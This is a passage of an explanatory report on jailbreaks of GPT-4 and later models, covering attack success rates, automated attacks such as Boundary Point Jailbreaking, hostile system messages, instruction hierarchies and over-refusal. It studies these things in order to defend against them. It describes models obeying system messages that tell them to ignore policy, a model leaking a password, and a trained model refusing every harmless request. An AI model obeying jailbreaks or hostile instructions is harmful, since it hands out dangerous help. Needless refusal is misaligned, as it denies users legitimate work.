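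Still, the evidence from 2023 cannot establish that the weakness is "inherent." Training weighs safety against other aims, but safety need not lose a fixed share of the time. A developer could give refusals much more weight, though the model would then refuse harmless requests as well. The argument shows that this tradeoff exists, but not how large it is. A list of successful attacks also doesn't prove that new ones can always be found. If each new attack takes longer to find than the last, jailbreaks might still exist in principle but require too much effort for most people. None of these studies systematically measured the effort needed to find a new attack.

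Automation was already making jailbreaks easier to produce. Yong and colleagues cited an attack in which a program searched for strings of text that could jailbreak small, openly available models. The strings also worked on the launch version of GPT-4, with a reported success rate of 47%. Wei and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify the sensitive words in a request, which they then disguised. This partly automated attack succeeded on 34% of their requests.

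Wei and colleagues therefore called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards at least as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64 will miss a harmful request written in it. The researchers also suggested that fully resolving competing objectives might require building human values into pre-training instead of adding them afterwards. OpenAI had filtered some erotic text out of GPT-4's pre-training data, but otherwise it waited until fine-tuning to teach the model what to refuse, which is the order Wei and colleagues blamed.

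## Did later models remain open to jailbreaks?

OpenAI wrote in GPT-4's launch post that safety training would have to reach "extremely high degrees of reliability" as the risk from each token of output rose. That risk is now much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, released in September 2026, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

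Later models' safeguards are also more reliable, though the improvement varies with the model, the subject of the request and the test. Testers still find jailbreaks, but on the best-defended subjects this may now take an expert hours or longer instead of minutes.

### OpenAI's own scores

OpenAI published no jailbreak success rates for GPT-4, but its later system cards include them. In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI (2025) compared the model with GPT-4o, which GPT-4.5 built on, and with o1 and o3-mini, two reasoning models trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. In all four tests below, a higher score means safer behaviour and 1 is perfect.

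| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from human testers | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | not given |
| StrongREJECT, most effective tenth of attacks | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.34 | not given |
| Attack prompts created for o3-mini | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Attack prompts created for OpenAI's "deep research" agent | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

GPT-4.5 scored 0.99 on one jailbreak test and only 0.34 on another because the tests represent different attackers. The first measured the model's accuracy across a collection of jailbreaks supplied by human testers, so it represents someone using a typical jailbreak from that collection. The second used StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark for scoring jailbroken answers. OpenAI tried common published attacks on each harmful prompt and counted only the 10% that worked best on that prompt, which represents someone who already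 knows which attack suits each request.

OpenAI generated the first of the two sets of attack prompts against o3-mini alone, so it was full of prompts that o3-mini handled badly. OpenAI itself pointed out that o3-mini's low score on this set was to be expected. That score is therefore a poor guide to how o3-mini ranks against other models. On the other set, o3-mini did much better than GPT-4o.

Comparisons within a single test, such as StrongREJECT, are more reliable. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, with methods similar to those used for GPT-4o, including RLHF. GPT-4.5 was no harder to jailbreak than GPT-4o on StrongREJECT, which fits the argument by Wei and colleagues that making models bigger would not remove the weakness. The reasoning model o1 did far better. OpenAI says this is because a model that reasons before answering can apply the safety rules it has learned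 to the request.

Even o1's lead depended on the test. In an online arena run by the security company Gray Swan, people tried to get harmful output from the models. OpenAI reported that 6% of attempts to get harmful text from o1 succeeded, against about 3.5% for GPT-4o. For malicious code, the rates were 5% for o1 and 6% for GPT-4o. Unlike a fixed benchmark of published attacks, an arena lets people change their approach when a model refuses. The percentages also depend on how many weak attempts people submitted, so a rate of 6% doesn't mean that a persistent attacker would fail 94% of the time.

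By 2026 OpenAI was using harder tests. For the GPT-6 models, it assembled a fixed set of prompts written by other AI models that it had told to jailbreak GPT models. Each model's score is how often it refused to give unsafe help.

| Subject of the request | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
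| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyberattacks | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

OpenAI's models neither became much easier to jailbreak between 2025 and mid-2026 nor suddenly became almost immune afterwards, though this table could suggest both. OpenAI explained that the prompts were designed to beat the earlier models, which is why those models scored so low. The scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 therefore cannot be compared with GPT-4.5's 0.34 or 0.99.

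The same design makes the GPT-6 models look stronger, because nobody had selected prompts that beat them. As a precaution, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data, so Astra could not have scored well on those just by learning that attacker's methods. Astra's improvement over its predecessors is probably real, but its size reflects the choice of prompts as much as the model.

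A fixed list of prompts also leaves out persistence. In a second test, an automated attacker held a conversation with the model, read its answers and changed tactics. The model passed only if it avoided giving unsafe help in every one of *n* attempts. This standard quickly becomes demanding. Suppose that a model refuses each attempt with probability 0.915, Astra's score for cyberattacks, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of holding out through ten attempts is then

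0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.41

or 41%. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from failures and a model that resists one version of an attack may resist its variants too. But the sum shows why a refusal rate above 90% falls well short of "extremely high" reliability. OpenAI reported that Astra did better than earlier models on this test as well, against attackers quite different from those used in its training.

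OpenAI ran both tests on the models alone, without the classifiers used alongside them in its products. It also warned that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

The company then attacked Astra with its safeguards switched on. One measured part of its automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip. The searches found new jailbreaks that got the system to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies, which could see more of the safeguards' decisions than an ordinary user can, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

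OpenAI still expects any model based on deep learning to have some universal jailbreaks, which work across many different forbidden requests. Its stated aim is to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" finding them. This goal is more modest than the one in GPT-4's launch post, and assessing it requires measuring how much work an attack takes.

### How much effort an attack takes

Jailbreak reports from the days after a release are a poor guide to how much effort a jailbreak takes. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, security researchers announced jailbreaks the next day, much as Adversa AI had done within hours of GPT-4's release. Such announcements prove that a jailbreak exists but seldom include how many people tried, for how long, or how harmful the answers were.

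The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests leading models, said the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The institute also timed its experts as they tried to get help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects, from two leading systems released six months apart. The first took an expert 10 minutes because a publicly known attack still worked, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

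That is roughly a 40-fold increase, and the institute expected a novice to need far longer than its experts did. But it compared only two systems and named neither, so the figure doesn't show that any one company's models improved by that much. Seven hours is also only about one working day, which would stop a curious user but not a skilled and determined one. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, other people can copy it until the developer blocks it.

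Protection was much weaker on other subjects. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and that some systems answered certain harmful requests without one. Models whose weights anyone can download were especially hard to protect, because users can cheaply train the refusals away and developers cannot recall copies to fix them.

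More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attack. The institute compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute thought the effort a developer had put into its defences mattered most.

The institute added that a more capable model can be easier to attack, for example when it can interpret a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model cannot. Wei and colleagues had warned of this in 2023.

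Evidence from 2026 suggests that the strongest defences have become considerably harder to break. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. This is the developer's own account, and total hours across many teams are not comparable with the time one expert takes to succeed. Still, testers of this kind would very likely have broken Fable 5 if they could have done it in a day.

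Current safeguards look less reliable in biology. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one in six still got an answer. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. SecureBio and OpenAI may draw the line between harmful and harmless requests differently. When testing Sol, SecureBio also noted that the answers a model does give can vary a lot in risk.

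Automation may matter more than expert time in the long run. An attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking uses a computer search to find text that gets a request past a developer's classifiers, without access to the system's inner workings. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) called it the strongest universal jailbreak against safeguards then in use. In the paper's tests on three Claude models that Anthropic protects with such classifiers, between 92% and 100% of requests got through. The tests used only 25 harmful biology prompts, and all three models were older than Fable 5. But a single run of the search had produced 135 variants of the attack, so the hours an expert needs to invent one may soon be a poor measure of how hard a model is to jailbreak.

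### What a successful jailbreak yields

As with GPT-4, a forbidden answer is not always a useful one, and researchers disagree about how much a jailbreak really gives the attacker.

The 2024 paper that introduced the StrongREJECT benchmark cast doubt on earlier jailbreak results, finding that many attacks counted as successes produced vague or useless answers. The benchmark consists of requests for specific harmful information, and its automated grader scores how useful an answer is as well as whether the model refused. The paper's proposed explanation was that jailbreaks able to get past safety training tend to make the model less capable. Yong and colleagues had seen something similar with GPT-4, whose answers in Hmong and Guarani were often unclear.

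Later researchers named this loss the "jailbreak tax". If it were large and permanent, it would be a second defence, because an attacker who got past the refusals would reach only a weakened model. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether developers can rely on it.

They collected 28 jailbreaks from outside researchers in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, from government testers in the UK and US, and from published papers. Nineteen of them disguised the request with a cipher. The other nine used methods such as role-play. The researchers applied each jailbreak to five sets of multiple-choice questions on science, mostly biology. They used scientific reasoning as a stand-in for harmful biological capability, because attackers had developed many of the jailbreaks against safeguards on biological weapons. They ran the tests on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to the much stronger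 Opus 4.6, and tried ten ways of asking each question. For each jailbreak they kept the best result, on the assumption that a real attacker would also look for the phrasing that worked best. They then calculated

relative loss = (accuracy without jailbreak − accuracy with jailbreak) ÷ accuracy without jailbreak

When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, or 20.4 percentage points. Opus 4.6, allowed to reason for as long as it could, lost 7.7%, or 7.1 points. On four of the five sets of questions, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 came within a few points of what its predecessor, Opus 4.5, scored without a jailbreak.

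Much of the difference comes from how well the models could decode ciphers. The researchers read transcripts from three of the models and found that Haiku 4.5 often failed to decode the disguised question and so did not answer. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku could not. In 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed in the same way on Base64.

Across all the models, the accuracy lost to jailbreaks averaged 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly tested recall. Longer and more elaborate jailbreaks reduced accuracy more. In a preliminary experiment in which a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a task over many steps, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Planning an attack is closer to a long task than to a multiple-choice quiz, so the 7.7% figure may understate how much a jailbreak hinders serious misuse.

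An attacker also has to get past the classifiers, and most of the 28 jailbreaks could not. Some complex ciphers evaded them more than half of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking was the only attack that combined high evasion with a small loss of accuracy on all three protected models. The loss was 2% with Opus 4.6 reasoning at full length. Variants that were better at evading the classifier did not reduce accuracy further.

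The two papers can be reconciled. StrongREJECT warned against counting every answer as a successful jailbreak, which still holds for weak models and for clumsy or elaborate attacks. Zhu and colleagues showed that this warning gives little reassurance about the strongest models under the best attacks. The AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own tests, in which the forbidden information it obtained with universal jailbreaks was almost as accurate as that from a comparable model without safeguards. Zhu and colleagues recommended that developers stop relying on jailbreaks to reduce a model's capability when they argue that it is safe to release.

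OpenAI's 2023 remark that harmful capabilities "remain latent" is more serious now than it was at the time, because GPT-4's successors have more dangerous knowledge and a good jailbreak recovers more of it intact.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a reported jailbreak contributed to a commercial model being taken off the market. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted twin Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

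Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government did not publish its order. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the evidence that a jailbreak prompted the order comes mainly from Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

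Anthropic had said when it released Fable 5 that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any developer. It saw the Amazon finding as a minor example of this known limit, since several weaker models could produce the same results. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, went further and described the research as ordinary defensive work after Anthropic showed it to her (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). The government evidently judged the risk differently, and its published rules did not specify how serious a jailbreak had to be before it would step in.

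Like the research on jailbroken answers, the dispute was about how much an attacker gains. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

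The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during everyday programming.

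## Was the system message the easiest way past GPT-4's safety training?

OpenAI's claim that system messages were "the easiest way" to jailbreak GPT-4 was probably true in March 2023 for anyone who could write one. Most people with access to GPT-4 could not write them, because OpenAI offered system messages only to developers using the API. The claim is about developers misusing the system message, but OpenAI's first published remedy dealt mainly with users overriding it.

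### Why a system message could undo the safety training

OpenAI trained GPT-4 so that developers could customise it. A school may want a tutor that never gives away the answer, and a game studio may want a rude pirate. The model therefore has to accept unusual roles from the system message and keep to them throughout a conversation. A hostile developer can exploit this behaviour by assigning a harmful role. OpenAI allowed customisation only "within bounds", but GPT-4 sometimes failed to recognise when a role went too far.

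The system card's example of a system message attack took very little skill. Its two-sentence system message gives the model the outlook of a misogynist online subculture, offers academic purposes as a pretext, and tells the model to promote that outlook subtly. The user then asks a short, open question about women, and GPT-4-launch replies with demeaning generalisations. The role-play attack beside it, which a user types into the conversation, needs a full paragraph of rules. OpenAI warned that it had cherry-picked the card's examples to illustrate particular problems, so they don't show how often such attacks worked.

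The user in this example has done nothing wrong and may not know that the system message exists. In most jailbreaks the user is the attacker, but a hostile system message can also harm the people who use a product.

Wei and colleagues found that the jailbreak Evil Confidant worked much better as a system message than as a user message, but their strongest attack needed only user messages. Both results fit well with OpenAI's claim in the system card that the system message was "one of the most effective methods". Whether it was the easiest is harder to judge, because writing a two-sentence system message and copying a jailbreak from a website are both easy, and nobody measured the effort involved.

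### Hostile authors and disobedient users

OpenAI's admission was about developers who write system messages that tell the model to misbehave. People often confuse this with another failure, in which the developer writes a reasonable system message and a user talks the model out of following it. For example, a shop might tell its chatbot to discuss only the shop's products, and a customer might persuade it to do something else.

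A model should follow its system message more strictly to prevent users from overriding it, but should be more willing to disobey the message when a hostile author wrote it. A developer who only trains the model to follow system messages more strictly could therefore make the hostile author problem worse.

GPT-4 could suffer from both problems because it followed system messages but could also follow users who contradicted them. In 2023, OpenAI introduced Chat Markup Language, a format that labels system text separately from user text. Albert reported in his newsletter that OpenAI saw the format as an opportunity to reduce, and eventually solve, attacks that slip in unauthorised instructions. The labels let a model distinguish the developer's text from the user's, but the model still had to learn which to follow when they conflicted, and when to follow neither.

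### Who could write a system message

At launch, OpenAI's API waitlist limited how many people could write adversarial system messages. OpenAI invited some developers on the first day and planned to admit more gradually, "to balance capacity with demand". Its stated reason was a shortage of computing power, but admitting developers slowly also gave it time to learn from the first adversarial system messages it detected.

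ChatGPT subscribers could use GPT-4 immediately, but OpenAI promised them system messages only "soon". Until then, subscribers without API access could attempt jailbreaks only through user messages, like the ones Albert collected on his website. The API waitlist didn't prevent user override, since anyone using a product built on GPT-4 could attempt it.

OpenAI lifted these limits within months. It opened the GPT-4 API to paying developers in July 2023, and in November it introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that subscribers can create by writing instructions in plain language and then share. The instructions function like a system message. Sharing also increased the risk from hostile authors, because one person could write a jailbreak into a custom GPT and others could use it without knowing how it worked.

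In May 2024, a hacker known as Pliny the Prompter released "Godmode GPT", a custom GPT with a jailbreak built into its instructions. OpenAI soon removed it and told the news site Futurism that it had violated the company's policies. Godmode GPT ran on GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, so a hostile author could still exploit the weakness OpenAI had described at GPT-4's launch 14 months earlier. OpenAI could remove this custom GPT quickly because the company hosted it and its creator had advertised it. A hostile developer who used the API quietly would have been harder to find.

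### What DecodingTrust measured

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen et al., 2023), the most detailed test of hostile system messages on GPT-4, came out three months after the launch. It compared the launch version, gpt-4-0314, with the GPT-3.5 version from the same month on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, stereotypes and privacy.

For toxicity, they used the same collection of sentence openings that OpenAI had used when it reported that GPT-4 produced toxic text only 0.73% of the time. They chose 1,200 openings that tend to provoke toxic text and 1,200 harmless ones, and had each model continue every opening 25 times. An automated classifier scored each continuation from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or higher.

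| System message | Model | Provocative openings | Harmless openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-3.5 | 32% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary | GPT-4 | 31% | 0.3% |
| Hostile | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 99% |
| Hostile | GPT-4 | 100% | 100% |

With an ordinary system message, GPT-4 was about as safe as GPT-3.5 or slightly safer. When the system message told GPT-4 to ignore OpenAI's policy and preferably be rude and toxic, it produced toxic text for every opening, including the harmless ones. OpenAI's 0.73% figure therefore described GPT-4 fairly only when nobody had told it to behave badly.

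The 100% counts every opening that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25. The models differ more on a second measure, for which Wang and colleagues took the highest toxicity score among the 25 continuations of each opening and averaged these scores. For harmless openings, a hostile system message raised this average from 0.13 to 0.76 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.11 to 0.91 for GPT-4.

These figures do not isolate the effect of the system message, because the researchers repeated most of the hostile instructions in the user message to reinforce them. In a further experiment, they focused on the system message and wrote 33 hostile versions of it. Some were plain instructions to be offensive, while others used role-play, disguised the request as a different task, or asked for the answer as a computer program. All 33 could elicit toxic text, and GPT-4 was more toxic on average than GPT-3.5.

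Plain instructions worked best on average. Wang and colleagues suggested that the longer role-play messages were harder for the models to follow. This result is probably the best evidence for OpenAI's description of the system message as the "easiest" way past the safety training, since an attacker who could write the system message did not need a clever trick.

The test of stereotypes showed a larger gap between the models. The researchers combined 16 stereotypes, three wordings of each and 24 groups of people into 1,152 statements, and asked the models 25 times whether they agreed with each one. They then calculated

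agreement index = (number of answers that agree) ÷ 25

so that 0 means the model never agreed and 1 means it always did. A system message that merely permitted offensive answers had little effect. Compared with an ordinary one, it raised the average index by 0.008 for GPT-3.5 and 0.057 for GPT-4. Telling the model to be biased against the particular group in the statement raised it by a further 0.346 for GPT-3.5 and 0.535 for GPT-4.

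Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but easier to mislead, potentially because it "follows (misleading) instructions more precisely". They saw a similar pattern in some of their tests of privacy and moral judgement. If they are right, OpenAI made GPT-4 more vulnerable to malicious prompts by making it better at following instructions, which is an improvement that honest developers wanted.

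The results fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it by varying how well a single model follows instructions. GPT-3.5 may also have resisted hostile system messages partly because it followed all system messages less closely. Because of this concern, the researchers usually put their task descriptions in the user message. GPT-3.5's apparent resistance may therefore resemble its resistance to Base64, which it could not decode well enough for the attack to work.

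*DecodingTrust* is strong evidence that a hostile system message could make GPT-4 abusive and bigoted, but much weaker evidence that one could make it give accurate instructions for something dangerous. The three most effective of the paper's 33 system messages told the model to add swear words, which a toxicity classifier readily detects.

### Ranking the developer above the user

OpenAI's first published remedy was to rank instructions by their source. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that models were open to many attacks because they often gave a developer's system message no more weight than text from users or strangers. They compared this to a computer that runs every program with full control over the machine. OpenAI, where they worked, would instead train models in an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions prevail in a conflict.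 The system message came first, then the user's message, then text from tools such as web searches. (The lowest rank was meant for instructions hidden in web pages and files.)

A model that ignored everything users told it to do would have been useless, so the researchers trained it on two kinds of example. In the first, the lower-ranked instruction was compatible with the higher one. The researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as though it had received the whole request at once. In the second, the instructions conflicted, and the researchers trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it had no sensible way to continue.

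They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on this material and compared it with a copy trained without it. The hierarchy made the model more resistant on all of their main tests, by as much as 63% for attempts to extract the contents of the system message. It also improved resistance by up to 34% against kinds of attack they had deliberately left out of the training. Describing the hierarchy in a system message, without training, worked much less well.

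The trained model became worse at answering two sets of harmless prompts that the researchers had designed to resemble attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected more data to solve this. They also thought their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

This hierarchy is meant to stop users from overriding the system message. In principle, it gives no protection when the person writing the system message is hostile, because their instructions rank highest. But in their two jailbreak tests, Wallace and colleagues put the jailbreak in the system message, and training still improved the model's resistance by over 30%. If the model had learned only to obey the system message, it should have done worse. It may instead have learned to resist any text that looks like an attack, wherever it appears. That would also explain why it refused more harmless requests written in the style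 of a jailbreak, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

### Ranking OpenAI's rules above the developer

In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of the Model Spec, a public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. This addressed the risk of a hostile person writing the system message more directly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, developers and users controlled whatever the document's rules did not, so a developer could not use a system message to cancel those rules.

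OpenAI made the order explicit in its February 2025 revision of the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that runs from the platform, meaning OpenAI, to the developer and then to the user. The *Model Spec* (2025) also separates platform-level rules from defaults, which developers or users can change. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the revision, noted that the earlier rules, which had been outside the chain of command, were now part of it. Whoever controls the platform level can therefore change the other rules. The chain protects against a hostile developer but depends on OpenAI being trustworthy.

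Two invented cases show what each ranking adds. In one, a shop uses the system message to tell a chatbot to keep a discount code secret, and a customer tells the chatbot to ignore that instruction. In the other, a developer uses the system message to tell the model to help people forge receipts, and a user asks for one.

| Case | Developer ranks above user | OpenAI's rules rank above both |
|---|---|---|
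| User override: customer demands the secret code | The model keeps the code secret | The model keeps the code secret |
| Hostile author: developer orders help with forgery | Developer and user agree, so the ranking gives no reason to refuse | The model refuses, because OpenAI's rule outranks the developer |

Wallace and colleagues' hierarchy resolves the first case but not the second, in which the developer and the user want the same thing. The model might still refuse because of its other safety training. The ranking would help only if it included an authority above the developer whose instructions conflicted with the developer's.

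The protection covers only OpenAI's firm rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set that neither developers nor users can override, mostly prohibitions on behaviour that could contribute to catastrophe or physical harm, break the law or undermine the chain of command. Much else is a default, such as the one against abuse, which the model should generally set aside if a user asks for a roast. Some of the swearing that *DecodingTrust* counted as a failure might therefore be acceptable today if someone asked for it.

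The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledged in the same 2026 article that its production models do not yet fully follow it. Training can lag behind changes to the document and can never cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

### How well recent models follow the ranking

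In July 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a small model with instruction hierarchy training. Willison's *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* describes an early outside test, in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger spent part of a weekend attacking the model. He found that the training had little effect on common attacks and concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary". He advised developers not to rely on them alone to protect data or control sensitive tools. The test was informal and Willison gave no success rates, but a security boundary has to hold against almost every attempt, so even occasional failures would justify the advice.

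OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (February 2025) reports scores from four tests in which a user tries to override a system message. A score of 1 means the model always followed the system message.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message and user message conflict | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Maths tutor must not give away the answer | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Model must not output a certain phrase | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
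| Model must not reveal a password | 0.85 | 1 | 0.92 |

GPT-4o gave away the tutor's answer in two thirds of the tests, while the reasoning model o1 almost never did. But even o1 failed more than a fifth of the time in general conflicts between instructions. The password and tutor tests are narrow, with one clear rule each, and a model that does well on them can still fail more often in other kinds of conflict.

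Although OpenAI called this part of the card "Jailbreaks through conflicting message types", all four tests measure whether GPT-4.5 follows the system message over a conflicting user message, as it was trained to do. None of the scores indicates how GPT-4.5 would respond to a hostile system message.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better than its own best model, o3, when system and user messages conflicted. All three had perfect scores at protecting passwords. The conflict test favoured Claude because OpenAI replayed, unchanged, conversations that people had developed by attacking OpenAI's models, while an attacker working against Claude would have adapted to its answers.

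In a separate example, Opus 4 identified which instruction should take priority but still failed to follow it. It reasoned that a user was trying to extract a password and that it should not reveal it. Its reply then gave the password away while explaining that the user's message did not match it.

Some of the conversations show that a good model must sometimes disobey its system message, even when the message's author meant no harm. In one, the system message told the models to speak only in poems, and the user then described a possible life-threatening emergency. Every model dropped the poetry and gave direct advice. This counted as a failure on the test, but OpenAI rightly regarded it as a success.

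The joint exercise also provides rare evidence of how newer models handle hostile system messages. OpenAI tried about 20 variations on each of 60 forbidden questions. "Evil" system messages had only scattered success against the two Claude models, and rephrasing a harmful request as a question about the past worked better. A hostile system message was therefore not the most effective attack on those models. However, OpenAI did not publish separate success rates for these system messages, and it graded the answers with an automated system that it found made many errors.

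The 2026 results show clear progress in stopping users from overriding higher-ranked instructions. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a new set of training tasks, each with a simple rule from a higher-ranked source and a lower-ranked message designed to make the model break it. A short program checks whether the model followed the rule, so training does not depend on another model's fallible judgement. OpenAI trained a version of its small model GPT-5 Mini on these tasks.

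By this time OpenAI was using "developer" for the level that GPT-4's system message had occupied in 2023, and "system" for the level above it. After the training, GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 0.83 to 0.95 when developer and user instructions conflicted, and from 0.84 to 0.95 when system and user instructions did. It stayed at 0.86 when system and developer instructions conflicted.

This last test is the closest of the three to the hostile author problem because it measures whether a higher authority can overrule a developer. It is only an approximation, since OpenAI did not publish the test's contents and many of the conflicts may be about harmless matters such as the format of an answer. The result also comes from one small experimental model, so it does not show how OpenAI's larger products behave.

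The training lowered some scores. The model's chat answers beat o1's in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%, and a separate preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI listed its checks on general ability under the heading "No capability regressions", and scores in science and mathematics held steady.

Outside researchers have also found gaps in this work. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) observes that no published training method covers more than three or four levels of authority or tests every pair of levels against each other. It adds that none penalises a model more for breaking a rule at the top, such as a platform's safety rule, than for breaking one near the bottom.

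## Did GPT-4 refuse and hedge too much?

By late 2023, GPT-4 answered more than nine in ten harmless questions in a widely used test of over-refusal, and most of its refusals were to questions about the private details of fictional characters. A model OpenAI released in 2025 scored worse on the same questions. Hedging is harder to judge, because OpenAI gave no figure for how often GPT-4 hedged, and the best evidence spanning several years covers only medical disclaimers.

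### How training produces needless refusals

Safety training has to penalise needless refusals as reliably as harmful answers, because a model that refused every request would cause no harm but would be useless. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) described what happened when OpenAI's safety training did not do this.

They had human raters score several answers to each prompt and used the scores to train a model with RLHF. The model then scored perfectly on safety but refused every harmless request in their evaluation. Raters had instructions to collect varied answers, but the instructions didn't specify how often the bad answers to a harmless prompt should include a refusal. Only a third of the harmless prompts had one, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model learned to score a needless refusal almost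 as highly as a helpful answer, so the model trained with it lost almost no reward by refusing.

The safety examples that caused the excessive refusals made up only 1% of the reward model's data. The researchers corrected the problem by taking refusals from a hand-made list of about 50 and adding them to the data as bad answers to harmless prompts. Raters' own assumptions also influenced the training because their instructions were vague. Some raters preferred answers about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries.

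The experiment used a research model, so it doesn't prove that the same imbalance made GPT-4-early overcautious. But OpenAI had blamed underspecified instructions for that problem in 2023, and in this experiment such instructions did make a model overcautious.

OpenAI discouraged GPT-4 from refusing everything by rewarding it for answering prompts that OpenAI knew were safe. The boundary prompts closely resembled forbidden requests, so a model that refused every prompt containing an alarming word would lose reward on them. This taught GPT-4 to tell acceptable requests from forbidden ones.

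OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes an example in which a user asks how to find cheap cigarettes. Training changed the model's response from a refusal to a hedged answer, which named places to buy them but began by declining to endorse smoking and ended by recommending that the user quit.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 followed company policy on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29% more often than GPT-3.5. An answer can break such a policy by saying too much or too little, so the figure doesn't show how much over-refusal fell.

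### What rewarding answers achieved

Mu and colleagues supplied the measurements that were missing in 2023, using a refined version of GPT-4's rule-based reward model. Instead of asking a grader to pick one category from a long list, they asked it simple yes-or-no questions. Does the answer contain an apology? Does it refuse? Does it criticise the user? The grader's estimates then entered the reward:

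total reward = R + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Here R is the ordinary reward model's score, each φ is the estimated probability that a statement about the answer is true, or that the answer falls into a class such as "ideal", and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers took pairs of answers that their rules ranked as better and worse, and minimised the average of

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

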